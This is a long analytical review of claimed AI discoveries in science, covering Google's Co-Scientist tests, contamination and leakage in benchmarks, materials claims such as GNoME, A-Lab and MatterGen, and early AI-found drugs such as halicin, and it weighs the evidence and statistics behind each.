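This answer made a good test because the team had not yet published it. *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* (Gottweis, Penades and colleagues, 2025) explains that a new AI hypothesis can take decades to validate, whereas the researchers could check this one immediately. After two days, Co-Scientist ranked the team's own explanation first. Live Science reports in *Google's AI 'co-scientist' cracked 10-year superbug problem in just 2 days* that Penadés emailed Google to ask whether it had access to his research, and the company replied that it didn't.

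People later argued about what the system had been able to read. A forum discussion, *sparks of original thought*, cites a New Scientist report that the team had already published related work, a 2023 paper on how cf-PICIs take phage tails, and had supplied it to the system. At the time of that paper, the researchers believed a cf-PICI could take tails only from phages infecting the same cell. They later found that it could also pick up loose tails outside the cell, which explained the wide range of hosts. Penadés told New Scientist that everything the system needed was already published, but in separate pieces.

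The system therefore had much less left to work out than the headlines suggested. It may have had an advantage over the researchers if it did not make the assumption that had held them back. Combining published pieces, as Swanson did with fish oil, can be valuable, but it is different from inventing a mechanism with no hint in the published literature.

The prompt probably helped too. Gottweis and colleagues describe the background information as minimal, and the blog post *ay ay ay ai* notes that all of it was already public, but the people who chose it knew the answer. They asked how one element reaches many species and supplied a paper about stolen tails, which together point fairly directly towards tails. A researcher who didn't know the answer might have asked about something else or supplied ten other papers as well.

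The comparison between two days and ten years is also misleading. The ten years included the experiments that established the answer, and some of the papers the system read came out of the same work. Co-Scientist only proposed the hypothesis, and people could tell it was right because the team had already tested it. This was also only one question, and testing the system on fifty unpublished results from different laboratories would give a much better idea of how often it succeeds.

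### Leukaemia drugs

In its other two main tests, Co-Scientist proposed treatments that researchers then tried in the laboratory. In one test, Gottweis and colleagues gave it a list of 2,300 approved drugs and asked which might work against various cancers. They then focused on acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Oncologists chose five of the 30 top-ranked candidates to test on cells, and three (binimetinib, pacritinib and cerivastatin) reduced the viability of leukaemia cells.

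Binimetinib was the most potent, but doctors had already tried it against leukaemia. In a phase II trial, it had limited benefit for heavily treated patients whose disease had returned or resisted treatment. Co-Scientist suggested giving it to newly diagnosed patients instead. In a later analysis, however, it recommended the drug for frail, heavily treated patients, similar to those in the trial. The paper presents both suggestions as successes.

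The team then asked for drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against this leukaemia. Experts chose three of the proposals, and one, KIRA6, worked. The team emphasised the result in the KG-1a line of leukaemia cells, where KIRA6 reached half its maximum effect at 10 nanomolar, compared with 180 nanomolar in non-leukaemia control cells. The other three leukaemia lines required 144, 870 and 1,750 nanomolar. In two of the four lines, then, KIRA6 would affect the control cells at a lower dose than the leukaemia cells. Other researchers had already explored KIRA6's target in this leukaemia, and Co-Scientist rated the idea as only moderately novel.

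It is hard to say whether three out of five or one out of three is a good result, because the paper reports no tests of drugs that the system ranked low or that oncologists picked without it. One success in three is also consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%. Gottweis and colleagues call the experiments a first check and warn that a drug that works in cells may not work in patients.

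### Liver fibrosis

The liver study compared Co-Scientist with a person, but on a very small scale. Liver fibrosis is scarring that builds up after long-term damage. For *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* (Guan, Cui and colleagues, 2025), a team at Stanford and Google asked Co-Scientist about the role of epigenomic changes, which alter gene activity without altering the DNA sequence. The team told PsyPost (*Google's AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery*) that it had used a single prompt.

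Co-Scientist suggested three kinds of protein as drug targets. Gary Peltz, one of the researchers, reviewed the literature and chose two others. The team then grew tiny clusters of human liver cells, exposed them to a protein that causes scarring, and added drugs against each target. Drugs against two of Co-Scientist's three targets reduced scarring without harming the cells, but drugs against Peltz's two targets did not work.

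If two of five targets work and the lists are equally good, both successes will fall in the list of three 30% of the time. The result is encouraging, but the experiment is far too small to show that Co-Scientist chooses better than an expert. The team also added each drug at the same time as the protein that causes scarring, so the experiment tested whether the drugs prevent scars from forming, but patients usually have scars already. The clusters contained no immune cells, which are important in many liver diseases.

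The most promising drug was vorinostat, which US regulators had already approved for cancer. Guan and colleagues write that nobody had considered it as a treatment for liver fibrosis, but they also cite experiments in which it reduced fibrosis in rodents. A 2024 review, *Histone Deacetylase (HDAC) Inhibitors as a Novel Therapeutic Option*, describes a 2021 study in which vorinostat reduced the activity of collagen genes in human liver cells. Although the experiment was new, published research had already linked the drug to the disease.

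Google has since connected Co-Scientist to laboratory equipment. In *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World* (Schmidgall and colleagues, 2026), the system designed a way to make MXenes, a family of very thin layered materials, in a partly automated reactor. The reactor produced a layered material with important structural similarities to MXenes, a weaker result than making MXenes themselves.

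### Contamination and leakage

A test is contaminated if the answer was in the model's training data. The answer can also leak through the prompt, the supplied files or the retrieved literature. Kepler's third law is in standard astronomy textbooks, so repeating BACON's test with a modern language model would not show whether the model worked out the law or recalled it.

Even a small risk of contamination matters when a problem is hard. Suppose there is a probability *c* that the model saw the answer in training, in which case it always repeats it. Otherwise, it works out the answer with probability *r*. If the model answers correctly, the probability that it worked the answer out is

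*r*(1 − *c*) / (*r*(1 − *c*) + *c*).

If the chance of contamination (*c*) is 5%, and contamination guarantees a correct answer, the chance that a correct answer is uncontaminated depends on how hard the problem is. It is 90% for a fairly easy problem that the system would solve half the time without contamination (*r* = 50%), but only 16% for one so hard that *r* is 1%. The most impressive successes therefore most need a check for contamination.

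The usual defence is to ask about results published after the model's training data ends. But companies often give only rough dates for this, and a result may have appeared earlier in a talk, a preprint or a thesis. If the system can search the web, it can find the paper even if it was published after the training data ends. In mathematics, people have mistaken solutions that a system found in the literature for new ones. Unpublished answers, like the one in the gene-transfer test, are safer, but few laboratories have them and each can be used only once.

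Paraphrase checks, like the one Bao and colleagues ran on their puzzles, help detect leakage. They detect reworded answers more easily than hints, which can be as slight as the choice of question.

A more drastic approach is to train a model from scratch on old text only. Researchers could train one on documents from before 1915, describe the unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit, and see whether it comes up with anything like general relativity. They would need to keep out modern reprints and introductions, and the model would probably be weaker than current ones because it would have much less text to learn from. Even if no later text got in, the test would still have BACON's problem, because someone who knows about relativity would have chosen to ask about Mercury.

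### Scoring hypotheses against later papers

Researchers can also check many hypotheses at once by counting how many resemble work that people publish later. *DiscoveryRSI* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test for hypotheses in medicine and biology. The team had trained a model, DiscoveryRSI-27B, on records of how agents developed earlier hypotheses. To count as a match, a later paper had to supply something useful for developing or testing the hypothesis, such as an experimental design or a measurement. It did not have to confirm the hypothesis or even propose the same one.

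| Model | Start date for later papers | Matches | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DiscoveryRSI-27B | April 2025 | 74 of 1,176 | 6.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 | September 2026 | 14 of 257 | 5.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | August 2026 | 1 of 36 | 2.8% |
| GPT-6 | Depends on version | 59 of 2,341 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | May 2026 | 3 of 131 | 2.3% |

According to the abstract, DiscoveryRSI-27B largely outperformed GPT-6 and Claude, but the comparison supports little. All the searches ended on 14 October 2026, so DiscoveryRSI-27B's hypotheses could match about eighteen months of papers, and Claude's about five months. DeepSeek came close to the top match rate with at most six weeks of papers. The April 2025 start date for DiscoveryRSI-27B is also only a stand-in for the Qwen family of models, on which it is based. If its training data included later papers, some of its matches may be to papers it was trained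 on.

The format of the proposals also had a large effect. Software first looked for papers that shared at least three words with the first 6,000 characters of a proposal, and GPT-6 Luna then judged possible matches from the first 2,500 characters. Claude's proposals were typically about 41,000 characters long and often began with notes on sources and revisions. Only 11% of them passed the word search, compared with 30% of DiscoveryRSI-27B's. About 20% of each model's proposals that passed matched later papers. When the team searched by title instead, 95 of Claude's proposals passed, up from 15. If a fifth of those also matched, Claude's overall match rate would be about 15%, although the other models' rates might rise as well.

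Zhong and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems and report no significance tests. Many of the hypotheses are revisions of one another, so they are not independent. The published comparison leaves out the original Qwen model, so it doesn't show whether the training made any difference. It also doesn't show how often a hypothesis would match a later paper by chance.

### Controls for lucky answers

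*From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms* includes controls of this kind, but it scores hypotheses against hidden mechanisms rather than later papers. The team took mechanisms from 244 papers, turned each into a set of equations, and used the equations to generate artificial results under conditions taken from unrelated real datasets. It replaced the original scientific terms to make memory less useful. An agent sees some of the results and writes an explanation in ordinary language.

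A separate model reads the explanation without seeing the data. It predicts whether an outcome will rise, fall or stay the same when one condition changes, and the score is the share of correct predictions.

| Explanation | Easy tasks | Hard tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (empty control) | 16.7% | 16.8% |
| One that does not belong to the task (shuffled control) | 38.1% | 39.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.7% | 28.8% |
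| GPT-5.6 Sol, the best agent | 64.9% | 50.8% |
| True mechanism in words | 87.6% | 82.9% |
| True mechanism with equations | 96.8% | 97.5% |

The empty control scores below the 33% expected from random guessing, possibly because the model tends to predict no change when it has no information to use. The shuffled control is more informative because an irrelevant explanation still leads to definite predictions, nearly 40% of which are correct by luck. On hard tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol scores only about a quarter of the way from an irrelevant explanation to the true one, although it seems to do three times as well as the empty control. On easy tasks, it scores just over halfway.

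Claude Sonnet 5 scores below the shuffled control on hard tasks. This does not necessarily mean that its explanations were worse than irrelevant ones, because the team gave the empty-control score whenever an agent failed to deliver a valid answer. These failures occurred on 11 to 86 of the 300 tasks, depending on the agent.

Part of the difficulty was finding the relevant patterns in the data. On a sample of 40 tasks, two agents each gained 10 percentage points when they received a summary of how the results varied with the conditions. The team sorted tasks by difficulty using a simple statistical baseline that looks at the effect of each condition separately. Tasks were easy if the baseline got 70% to 90% of the predictions right, and hard if it got at most 40% right. On the easy tasks, the baseline did better than any of the agents. No human scientists took the test.

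### Why matching later work can reward the obvious

Unlike a benchmark built on an artificial mechanism, which has a right answer, one built on later papers has only a record of what researchers chose to publish. Researchers tend to publish the obvious next steps first, because many laboratories think of them. Suppose that papers on a given idea appear at random at an average rate of *λ* per year. The chance of at least one within *t* years is then 1 − e^(−*λt*). An obvious idea with a rate of one paper a year has a 78% chance of a match within eighteen months, while an unusual idea with a rate of one paper in twenty years has a 7% chance, even if both ideas are true.

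A model trained to do well on such a test could therefore learn to predict fashions in research. DiscoveryRSI-27B was not trained on its matches with later papers, but its training improved some qualities of its hypotheses and worsened others. Over two rounds, automated scores for how easily a hypothesis could be proved wrong rose from 4.00 to 6.20 out of 10, while scores for novelty fell from 4.87 to 4.58 and for importance from 6.48 to 6.04.

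Later papers can also be wrong, and they rarely report null results, so a correct prediction of no effect may have no published result to match. As more scientists use language models to choose their topics, some predictions will match later papers because the same models influenced those papers.

Scoring a system against a known answer can miss original ideas, as the gene-transfer test shows. Besides the answer that Penadés's team already had, Co-Scientist proposed several other explanations. Penadés said that they all made sense and that his team was now working on one it had never thought of. That explanation may turn out to be the system's most original contribution, but a test against the team's own paper would have counted it as wrong.

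## Case reports of new materials

Two problems have undermined well-known claims that AI systems discovered new materials. A predicted crystal may be one that nobody can make, and a powder made in the laboratory may turn out to be a compound chemists have known for decades. A complete claim of discovery has to meet five requirements.

| Requirement | Usual check | How the check can fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
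| Stability | Calculate the compound's energy and compare it with its competitors' | Nobody has calculated the strongest competitor |
| Synthesis | Make a sample that consists mostly of the compound | The same elements may form something else |
| Structure | Fit a model of the atoms' positions to X-ray measurements | Several structures can fit the same measurements |
| Novelty | Search databases and journals | Databases omit many published compounds |
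| Usefulness | Measure a property and compare it with existing materials | A known compound may do as well |

Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) point out in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* that chemists usually call a compound a material only once it has shown some use. By that standard, many of the new materials that have been announced are only compounds or predicted compounds.

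### The convex hull

A compound is stable if its atoms cannot lower their energy by rearranging into other compounds. To check this, researchers calculate each compound's formation energy, which is its energy per atom compared with the pure elements. They plot these energies against composition and draw the convex hull, the line a string would follow if pulled tight beneath the points. Compounds on the hull are stable, and a compound above it can release energy by splitting into its neighbours on the hull.

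Suppose that two elements, A and B, have formation energies of zero and that a known compound, AB, has −0.40 electronvolts (eV) per atom. A model proposes a new compound, A₃B, at −0.18 eV. A₃B is one quarter B, which puts it halfway between pure A and AB, so the hull there is at

½ × 0 + ½ × (−0.40) = −0.20 eV.

The candidate lies 0.02 eV, or 20 millielectronvolts (meV), per atom above the hull. Comparing total energies gives the same answer. The four atoms of A₃B have a total energy of −0.72 eV, but would have −0.80 eV as two atoms of A and one unit of AB. The difference is 0.08 eV, which divided by four atoms is 0.02 eV per atom.

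At −0.25 eV, A₃B would have been stable. But if a later calculation put another compound, A₂B, at −0.35 eV, the hull at A₃B's composition would fall to −0.2625 eV, and A₃B, now 12.5 meV above it, would no longer be stable. A claim of stability therefore depends on which other compounds people have considered.

The energies usually come from density functional theory (DFT), an approximate form of quantum mechanics. *Materials research with a general-purpose agent* (Pires, Cavignac and colleagues, 2026) puts DFT's typical errors at tens of meV per atom, about as large as the margin by which most compounds are stable. It adds that many compounds chemists have made lie above the calculated hull. Results also differ between databases. Of the 31 compounds that Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) looked up in more than one database for *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure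 Predictions*, 14 were below the hull in one and above it in another.

### Diffraction and disorder

Chemists usually identify what they have made by grinding a sample to powder and measuring how it scatters X-rays. The measurements show peaks at the angles where the scattering is strong. These angles depend on the spacing between layers of atoms, and the heights of the peaks depend partly on which elements are in the layers. In Rietveld refinement, software adjusts a proposed structure until its calculated peaks match the measured ones.

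Deciding whether a material is new becomes difficult when its crystal is disordered, meaning that two or more elements occupy the same kind of position at random. Sodium chloride and potassium chloride, for example, can form a single crystal, called a solid solution, in which sodium and potassium mix in any proportion. The possible compositions are endless and differ only slightly, so it is debatable whether each one is a new material.

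DFT calculations normally need every atom in a definite place, so databases of predicted compounds contain ordered structures. If the real compound is disordered, its ordered version can look like a new compound. Heat makes disorder more likely. When two elements share a position equally, the mixing lowers the free energy by *k*T ln 2 per mixed atom, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* the temperature. At 1,000 °C, this is 76 meV per mixed atom, or 38 meV per atom in the crystal if half of them are mixed. Hull calculations omit this energy because they are done for absolute zero, although it is larger than many predicted margins of stability.

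An ordered crystal often produces extra X-ray diffraction peaks that a disordered one lacks, and these can show whether a sample is ordered. But X-rays scatter off electrons, so elements with similar numbers of electrons are hard to tell apart. Di Gianluca and colleagues calculated that ordering iron and cobalt in one of their compounds would produce extra peaks at most 0.04% as strong as the main one, far too weak to detect.

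### GNoME

Google DeepMind published the results of GNoME, its program for predicting stable crystals, in November 2023. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) reports that earlier work had identified about 48,000 crystals calculated to be stable. GNoME's neural network picked promising candidates, density functional theory (DFT) calculations checked them, and the results became training data for the next round. The project found 2.2 million structures below the existing convex hull, the energy threshold for stability set by known materials. Many of these structures competed with one another, as A₃B and A₂B do, so the final list of stable structures had 384,870 entries.

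Merchant and colleagues also counted 736 stable structures that other laboratories had made without following GNoME's predictions. These matches work like a large rediscovery test and are good evidence that the method can find real crystals. They do not give a hit rate, because nobody had tried to make most of the other predicted structures.

Cheetham and Seshadri drew ten compounds at random from the list and found a matching structure for every one in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), the main catalogue of crystals that chemists have reported. Since all ten matched, at least 74% of the whole list probably has a match.

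A compound can, however, match a known structure without ever having been made. One of the ten, Ga₂Nb₂₀Os₈, has the same type of structure as a known compound of germanium, niobium and rhodium. Cheetham and Seshadri accept that a new composition in a known type of structure can be a new compound, and this prediction impressed them. Hf₄Ir₈N₄NbZr₁₁ impressed them much less. Hafnium and zirconium are chemically almost identical, and niobium would probably mix with them too. If all three count as one metal, M, the formula reduces to M₄Ir₂N, and Zr₄Ir₂N was already in the database.

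The symmetry of the predicted crystals suggests that this problem is widespread. Placing elements in separate positions when they would really mix makes a crystal less symmetrical. The two most common symmetry groups among known crystals account for about 16% of the ICSD but only about 2% of GNoME's list. About 11% of the list contains radioactive elements such as actinium and plutonium, which few laboratories could use.

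Cheetham and Seshadri conclude that GNoME produced a list of proposed compounds rather than new materials, because nobody had shown that any of them was useful. They still consider most of the compositions credible and expect the list to include some truly new compounds. They mainly criticize the claim of an "order-of-magnitude expansion in stable materials known to humanity", and that criticism is convincing.

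### The A-Lab

The A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, also made its compounds. Software based a recipe on published ones, and robots mixed and heated the powders and took X-ray measurements. A program then estimated what the product contained. If the target compound made up less than half of it, the software changed the recipe.

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported that the A-Lab made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days, a success rate of 71%. According to Chemistry World (2024), it ran 21 experiments a day, which works out to about six per target. The team chose its targets from entries marked "theoretical" in the Materials Project, a public database of calculated crystals. The label meant that they were not in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD).

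Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, raised objections on social media within days, then joined Leslie Schoop's group at Princeton for a full reanalysis. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) concluded that none of the compounds was new. They examined 36 compounds that the A-Lab paper classed as full successes, including two that had needed human help, and found at least one problem with 35.

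| Problem | Compounds affected |
| --- | --- |
| The calculated peaks fitted the measured ones very badly | 18 of 36 |
| The team fitted a different structure from the one predicted | 8 of 36 |
| Nothing showed that the elements were ordered, and a disordered version was known | 24 of 36 |
| The ICSD already contained the compound | 3 of 36 |

#### How known compounds came to look new

Mg₃NiO₄ is a clear example of missed disorder. The Materials Project predicted a crystal with magnesium and nickel in separate positions, which would produce an extra diffraction peak at about 21 degrees. The A-Lab's sample lacked this peak and looked like an ordinary solid solution of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide, which chemists have studied for years.

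The size of the crystal's repeating unit supports this. It measures 4.214 ångströms in magnesium oxide and 4.172 in nickel oxide, and in a solid solution it changes roughly in proportion to the mixture. The A-Lab's sample measured 4.203, so the share of nickel oxide should be about

(4.214 − 4.203) / (4.214 − 4.172) = 26%.

This is very close to the one part in four in the recipe. The robots had mixed and heated the ingredients correctly, but the product was not the ordered crystal the database had predicted.

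Five other targets were variants of Naples yellow, a lead antimony pigment that the ancient Egyptians used. Chemists had reported disordered versions of all five in the 1980s. For the variant containing tin, Leeman and colleagues could explain the A-Lab's measurements with the known disordered version and some tin oxide.

In other cases the automated fit was poor. The calculated pattern for KMn₃O₆ did not match several major peaks, and a known compound, K₀.₃MnO₂, fit the main peaks better. That compound forms when potassium permanganate is heated above 800 °C, and the A-Lab's procedure included a step at 1,000 °C.

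Leeman and colleagues trace many of these mistakes to the A-Lab's analysis, which checked for the target compound without properly considering whether known compounds could explain the same peaks. They argue that anyone claiming a new compound must first rule out known ones, and should prefer a simpler structure if it fits about as well.

The researchers who reanalyzed the A-Lab results reconstructed the measurements from published graphs and do not claim that their fits are definitive. When two elements scatter X-rays almost equally, as tin and antimony do, the diffraction patterns cannot show whether the crystal was ordered or disordered. For those compounds, the reanalysis shows that the A-Lab team had not proved it made the ordered crystal, but does not rule out that it did.

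#### The reply and the correction

Gerbrand Ceder, one of the project's leaders, replied in December 2023 with more data and maintained that the A-Lab had made the compounds it reported. He agreed that a person could do a better refinement, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. This is a fair defence of the robots, but it does not address the objection that the compounds were already known.

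Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues published an *Author Correction* in *Nature* in January 2026, explaining that they had meant the materials were new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They reanalysed the measurements by hand, confirmed 36 of the 40 successes and classed the other four as inconclusive. They also removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake. The paper's title now refers to "inorganic materials" instead of "novel materials".

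The corrected success rate is 36 of 57, or 63%. Di Gianluca and colleagues note that this includes partly disordered versions of a target. The result remains useful evidence that a robotic laboratory can plan and carry out the synthesis of many inorganic powders, but it no longer supports a claim of discovery. A 2026 review, *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery*, still credits the A-Lab with 41 "new compounds".

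### MatterGen

Microsoft's MatterGen is a diffusion model that generates crystals with a requested property. *A generative model for inorganic materials design* (Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues, 2025) describes a laboratory test of the model using bulk modulus, a measure of how strongly a material resists squeezing from all sides. The researchers generated 8,192 candidates for each of four target values. Filters for novelty, stability and oxygen content reduced the 32,768 candidates to 75, and experts picked four to make. One attempt succeeded, producing a disordered version of the predicted compound TaCr₂O₆.

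The target for this compound was 200 gigapascals (GPa). Four measurements averaged 158 GPa, with a maximum of 169. The abstract says the result was within 20% of the target, which is true of the maximum (about 16% below) but not of the average (21% below). Zeni and colleagues prefer the maximum because gaps between the grains of a powder sample make it seem softer than it is.

They also obtained the bulk modulus indirectly. They pressed a tiny tip into the sample to measure its Young's modulus *E*, or stiffness under stretching, and converted this using

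*K* = *E* / (3(1 − 2*ν*)).

Here *K* is the bulk modulus and *ν* is Poisson's ratio, which describes how much a material narrows when stretched. The *K* of 169 GPa uses a *ν* of 0.30, calculated with DFT. If the true *ν* were 0.25, the same measurement would give 135 GPa, so the comparison with the target is less certain than it looks.

#### Was the compound already known?

Juelsholt (2026) argues in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions* that the compound Zeni and colleagues reported was not new. Chemists had reported TaCrO₄ in 1971 and solved its structure a year later. TaCrO₄ has the same disordered structure as Zeni and colleagues' compound, but it has equal amounts of tantalum and chromium, while theirs has one part tantalum to two parts chromium. Both belong to a known solid solution.

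Juelsholt refitted Microsoft's X-ray data, starting from the known compound, and got a better match. In this fit, 43% of the metal in the sample was tantalum, closer to the 50% in TaCrO₄ than to the 33% in MatterGen's prediction. Zeni and colleagues had used a model in which the atoms do not vibrate, which is physically impossible and distorts the estimated proportions of the metals. Juelsholt admits that the new estimate could also be wrong, because Microsoft did not describe its instrument in enough detail.

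The title of Juelsholt's paper says that MatterGen "predicts compounds from the training dataset", but nobody had reported the exact composition TaCr₂O₆, so this is not simple contamination. The training data contained three ordered versions of TaCrO₄, and the disordered TaCrO₄ from 1972 was in the reference set that Zeni and colleagues used to check novelty. MatterGen seems to have proposed a close relative of crystals in its training data, and the novelty check did not detect the resemblance, even though it covered 117,652 disordered structures.

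TaCrO₄, a related compound already in the literature, has a reported bulk modulus of 181 GPa, which is closer to the 200 GPa target than that of the sample Microsoft made. The new compound therefore does not matter as an improvement on its relatives for this property.

The computational evidence for MatterGen is stronger. MatterGen generated more than 2,000 structures that matched ICSD crystals missing from its training data. In another test, the team looked for compounds with a calculated bulk modulus above 400 GPa, using at most 180 DFT property calculations. MatterGen found 106, while screening existing candidates found 40. Both counts include any compound within 100 meV per atom of the hull, a generous definition of stability that A₃B in the earlier example would easily meet. In a sample of MatterGen's unrestricted output, 75% of structures met this standard, but only 3% fell below the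 hull.

### New compounds in 2026

In one of the most careful recent tests, Di Gianluca and colleagues at the University of Florida tried to make 34 predicted compounds from three large databases that contain both conventional calculations and structures found with machine learning. They melted the elements together in an electric arc and compared each product's X-ray pattern with those of the predicted structure, disordered versions of it, and known compounds.

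| Result | Compounds |
| --- | --- |
| An ordered structure formed at the predicted composition | 8 |
| A disordered solid solution formed | 11 |
| A mixture of other compounds formed | 11 |
| The team could not identify the product | 4 |

After searching the literature more thoroughly, the team found that other chemists had already reported three of the eight ordered compounds. A 1974 paper had listed the composition of a fourth without giving its structure, and a fifth was an ordered relative of a known compound. The remaining three, GdPt₂Ge, TiPt₅Si and ZrPt₅Si, were completely new. Three out of 34 is a hit rate of 9%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 24%.

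All eight ordered compounds were among 11 candidates that passed three checks. A neural network had rated them unlikely to be disordered, one of the databases placed them below the hull, and at least one of their predicted low-energy structures was stable against small vibrations. Using these checks in advance would have raised the share that formed from 24% to 73%. But the team identified the checks from the same 34 results, so the checks may work less well on new compounds.

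The evidence that these compounds are new is stronger than it is for the A-Lab's or MatterGen's, but it is hard to call them discoveries by AI. People chose the targets, made the samples and decided how to interpret the measurements. Claude wrote analysis code and ran refinements on their instructions. The main paper also reports no useful property for the three compounds, and two of them are mostly platinum, which would make them expensive to use.

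An older project without modern AI had a much higher success rate. Gautier and colleagues, whose work the Florida team describes, limited their search to compounds with three elements in equal amounts and 18 outer electrons per formula unit, a family that chemists understand well. For each set of elements, they calculated a wide range of competing compounds. They tried to make 16 predicted compounds and succeeded with 15, none previously reported. The two success rates are not directly comparable, because the Florida team deliberately tested many kinds of compound. Still, combining chemical knowledge with ordinary calculation set a demanding baseline for any AI system. The study of AI in a company's materials laboratory has been withdrawn, so it cannot provide a better comparison.

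Other attempts have had mixed results. A group led by Nanyang Technological University in Singapore used machine learning to help make two new oxide crystals in 2025, according to Helix (2026), a science magazine at Northwestern University. Di Gianluca and colleagues describe another team that made seven of 16 target materials from a database, six of which were already known.

#### Proposals by a language-model agent

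Agents can now do much of the selection that chemists did in these projects. Pires and colleagues connected Claude Opus 5.5 to Alexandria, their database of about 15 million calculations, and to models that predict properties and a map of 17.4 billion possible reactions. They asked it for a cheap, non-toxic solar-cell material that nobody had tried in a cell. It answered in under five minutes without further help.

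The agent's first choice was SrSnS₂, which had a suitable band gap (the property that determines which light a solar cell can absorb). But the agent found that the best reaction to make it would release only 6 meV per atom. At furnace temperatures, random mixing of strontium and tin has a larger effect than that, so the product would probably be disordered. The agent therefore rejected the compound, avoiding the kind of mistake that affected the A-Lab's targets.

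The agent then chose Sr₂ZnP₂ and estimated its band gap at 1.63 eV; the team's more detailed calculation later gave 1.50 eV. A laboratory had made the compound once, in 2011, with half of the zinc positions empty, so the agent was proposing a new use for a known compound. In another test, it identified an unreported compound of barium, zirconium and sulphur and designed an experiment to check whether the compound exists, but nobody has made it yet. With only web search, the same agent proposed materials that researchers were already discussing, which suggests that the database and tools mattered a great deal. Each answer came from a single run, so the examples do not show how often the agent would choose well.

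#### Useful results from self-driving laboratories

Self-driving laboratories have produced clearer evidence of usefulness, often by improving recipes for known types of material. One system, SPINBOT, varied ten parameters in making perovskite solar cells and reached efficiencies above 23%. Researchers can easily compare these efficiencies with those of existing cells, and the result does not depend on whether the compound is new.

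In June 2026, North Carolina State University announced a more ambitious result in *Self-Driving Chemistry Lab Discovers Catalysts That Can Switch Products on Demand*. Its laboratory searched hundreds of catalyst recipes and reaction conditions for better ways to make industrial chemicals. A catalyst that can switch between products would clearly be useful, and the laboratory tested that use directly instead of predicting it from a crystal structure. Because the announcement comes from the university that built the system, an independent laboratory still needs to test the catalysts.

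## Case reports of drugs

Drug companies use the phrase "AI-discovered" for three achievements. A program may identify a target, which is a molecule in the body, usually a protein, whose activity affects a disease. It may design a new molecule that acts on a target. Or it may suggest a new use for an existing drug, as Google's AI co-scientist did for leukaemia. The choice of target matters most, because even a well-designed drug will fail if it acts on the wrong target. Ren, Aliper and colleagues (2024), in *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, point out that companies may learn they chose the wrong target only years later, when the drug fails in phase 2 trials.

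### From hit to approval

A drug candidate goes through roughly the following steps, and most candidates fail at one of them.

| Step | Typical scale | What success establishes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Target selection | Patient data, cells and animals | The target plausibly affects the disease |
| Hit | Thousands of compounds or more | A compound acts on the target, or on cells in a dish |
| Lead optimisation | Hundreds or thousands of variants | One version is potent, soluble and long-lasting enough to try |
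| Animal studies | Usually two species | Useful doses are not obviously toxic |
| Phase 1 | 20 to 100 people, usually healthy | People tolerate the drug, and researchers know how the body absorbs and clears it |
| Phase 2 | Dozens to several hundred patients | There are signs of benefit at a particular dose |
| Phase 3 | Hundreds to several thousand patients | Patients do better than on a placebo or an existing treatment |
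| Regulatory review | All the evidence so far | The benefits outweigh the risks |

Companies' claims about speed are usually about the steps before animal studies. Insilico Medicine, which designs drugs with AI, reports that its 22 drug candidates from 2021 to 2024 took an average of 12 to 18 months from the start of a project to being chosen, compared with a typical 2.5 to 4 years. Its chemists made and tested only about 60 to 200 molecules per project. If these figures are right, the company saves one to three years of a process that can take more than ten.

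### Halicin and later antibiotics

The first famous case was halicin, which a group at MIT announced in 2020. In *A Deep Learning Approach to Antibiotic Discovery*, Stokes, Yang and colleagues measured whether 2,335 compounds stopped the bacterium *E. coli* from growing, and 120 of them (5%) did. They trained a neural network on the results and had it rank about 6,100 drugs and drug candidates from an existing library. In the laboratory, 51 of 99 top-ranked compounds stopped growth, compared with two of the 63 ranked lowest.

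The 52% hit rate was about ten times the original screen's 5%, but the library contained many relatives of known antibiotics, which a chemist could also have picked out. The team therefore looked among the hits for a molecule that did not resemble known antibiotics, and chose one that other researchers had studied as a possible diabetes drug. They named it halicin. It killed several kinds of drug-resistant bacteria and treated two kinds of infection in mice. Halicin does partly resemble two drugs that doctors already use against infections, metronidazole and nitazoxanide, which also have a nitro group attached to a five-membered ring.

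The network then scored more than 107 million molecules from an online database. The team bought and tested 23 of them, and eight were active against at least one species. The evidence that the network works comes from those 23 tests, since the number of molecules scored shows only how fast it runs.

More than six years later, halicin is not an approved drug, and the main evidence that it treats infections still comes from mice. In 2023, Liu, Catacutan and colleagues trained a model on about 7,500 compounds to find drugs against *Acinetobacter baumannii*, a common cause of hospital infections. They tested 240 of the 6,680 compounds it ranked, and nine worked. The best, abaucin, kills this species while sparing many others. In 2025, another MIT group used generative models to design antibiotics instead of picking them from a list. The group managed to make 24 of the designs. Seven had selective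 antibacterial activity, and two of those worked in mice. All of these compounds are hits or early leads with most of the steps to approval still ahead, so it is premature to call any of them a new antibiotic.

### Baricitinib for Covid-19

Testing an old drug for a new use can skip several of those steps, because doctors already know a safe dose. Baricitinib is a pill for rheumatoid arthritis that calms the immune system by blocking enzymes called Janus kinases. In February 2020, Richardson, Griffin and colleagues at the London company BenevolentAI and Imperial College London suggested in *The Lancet* that it might treat Covid-19.

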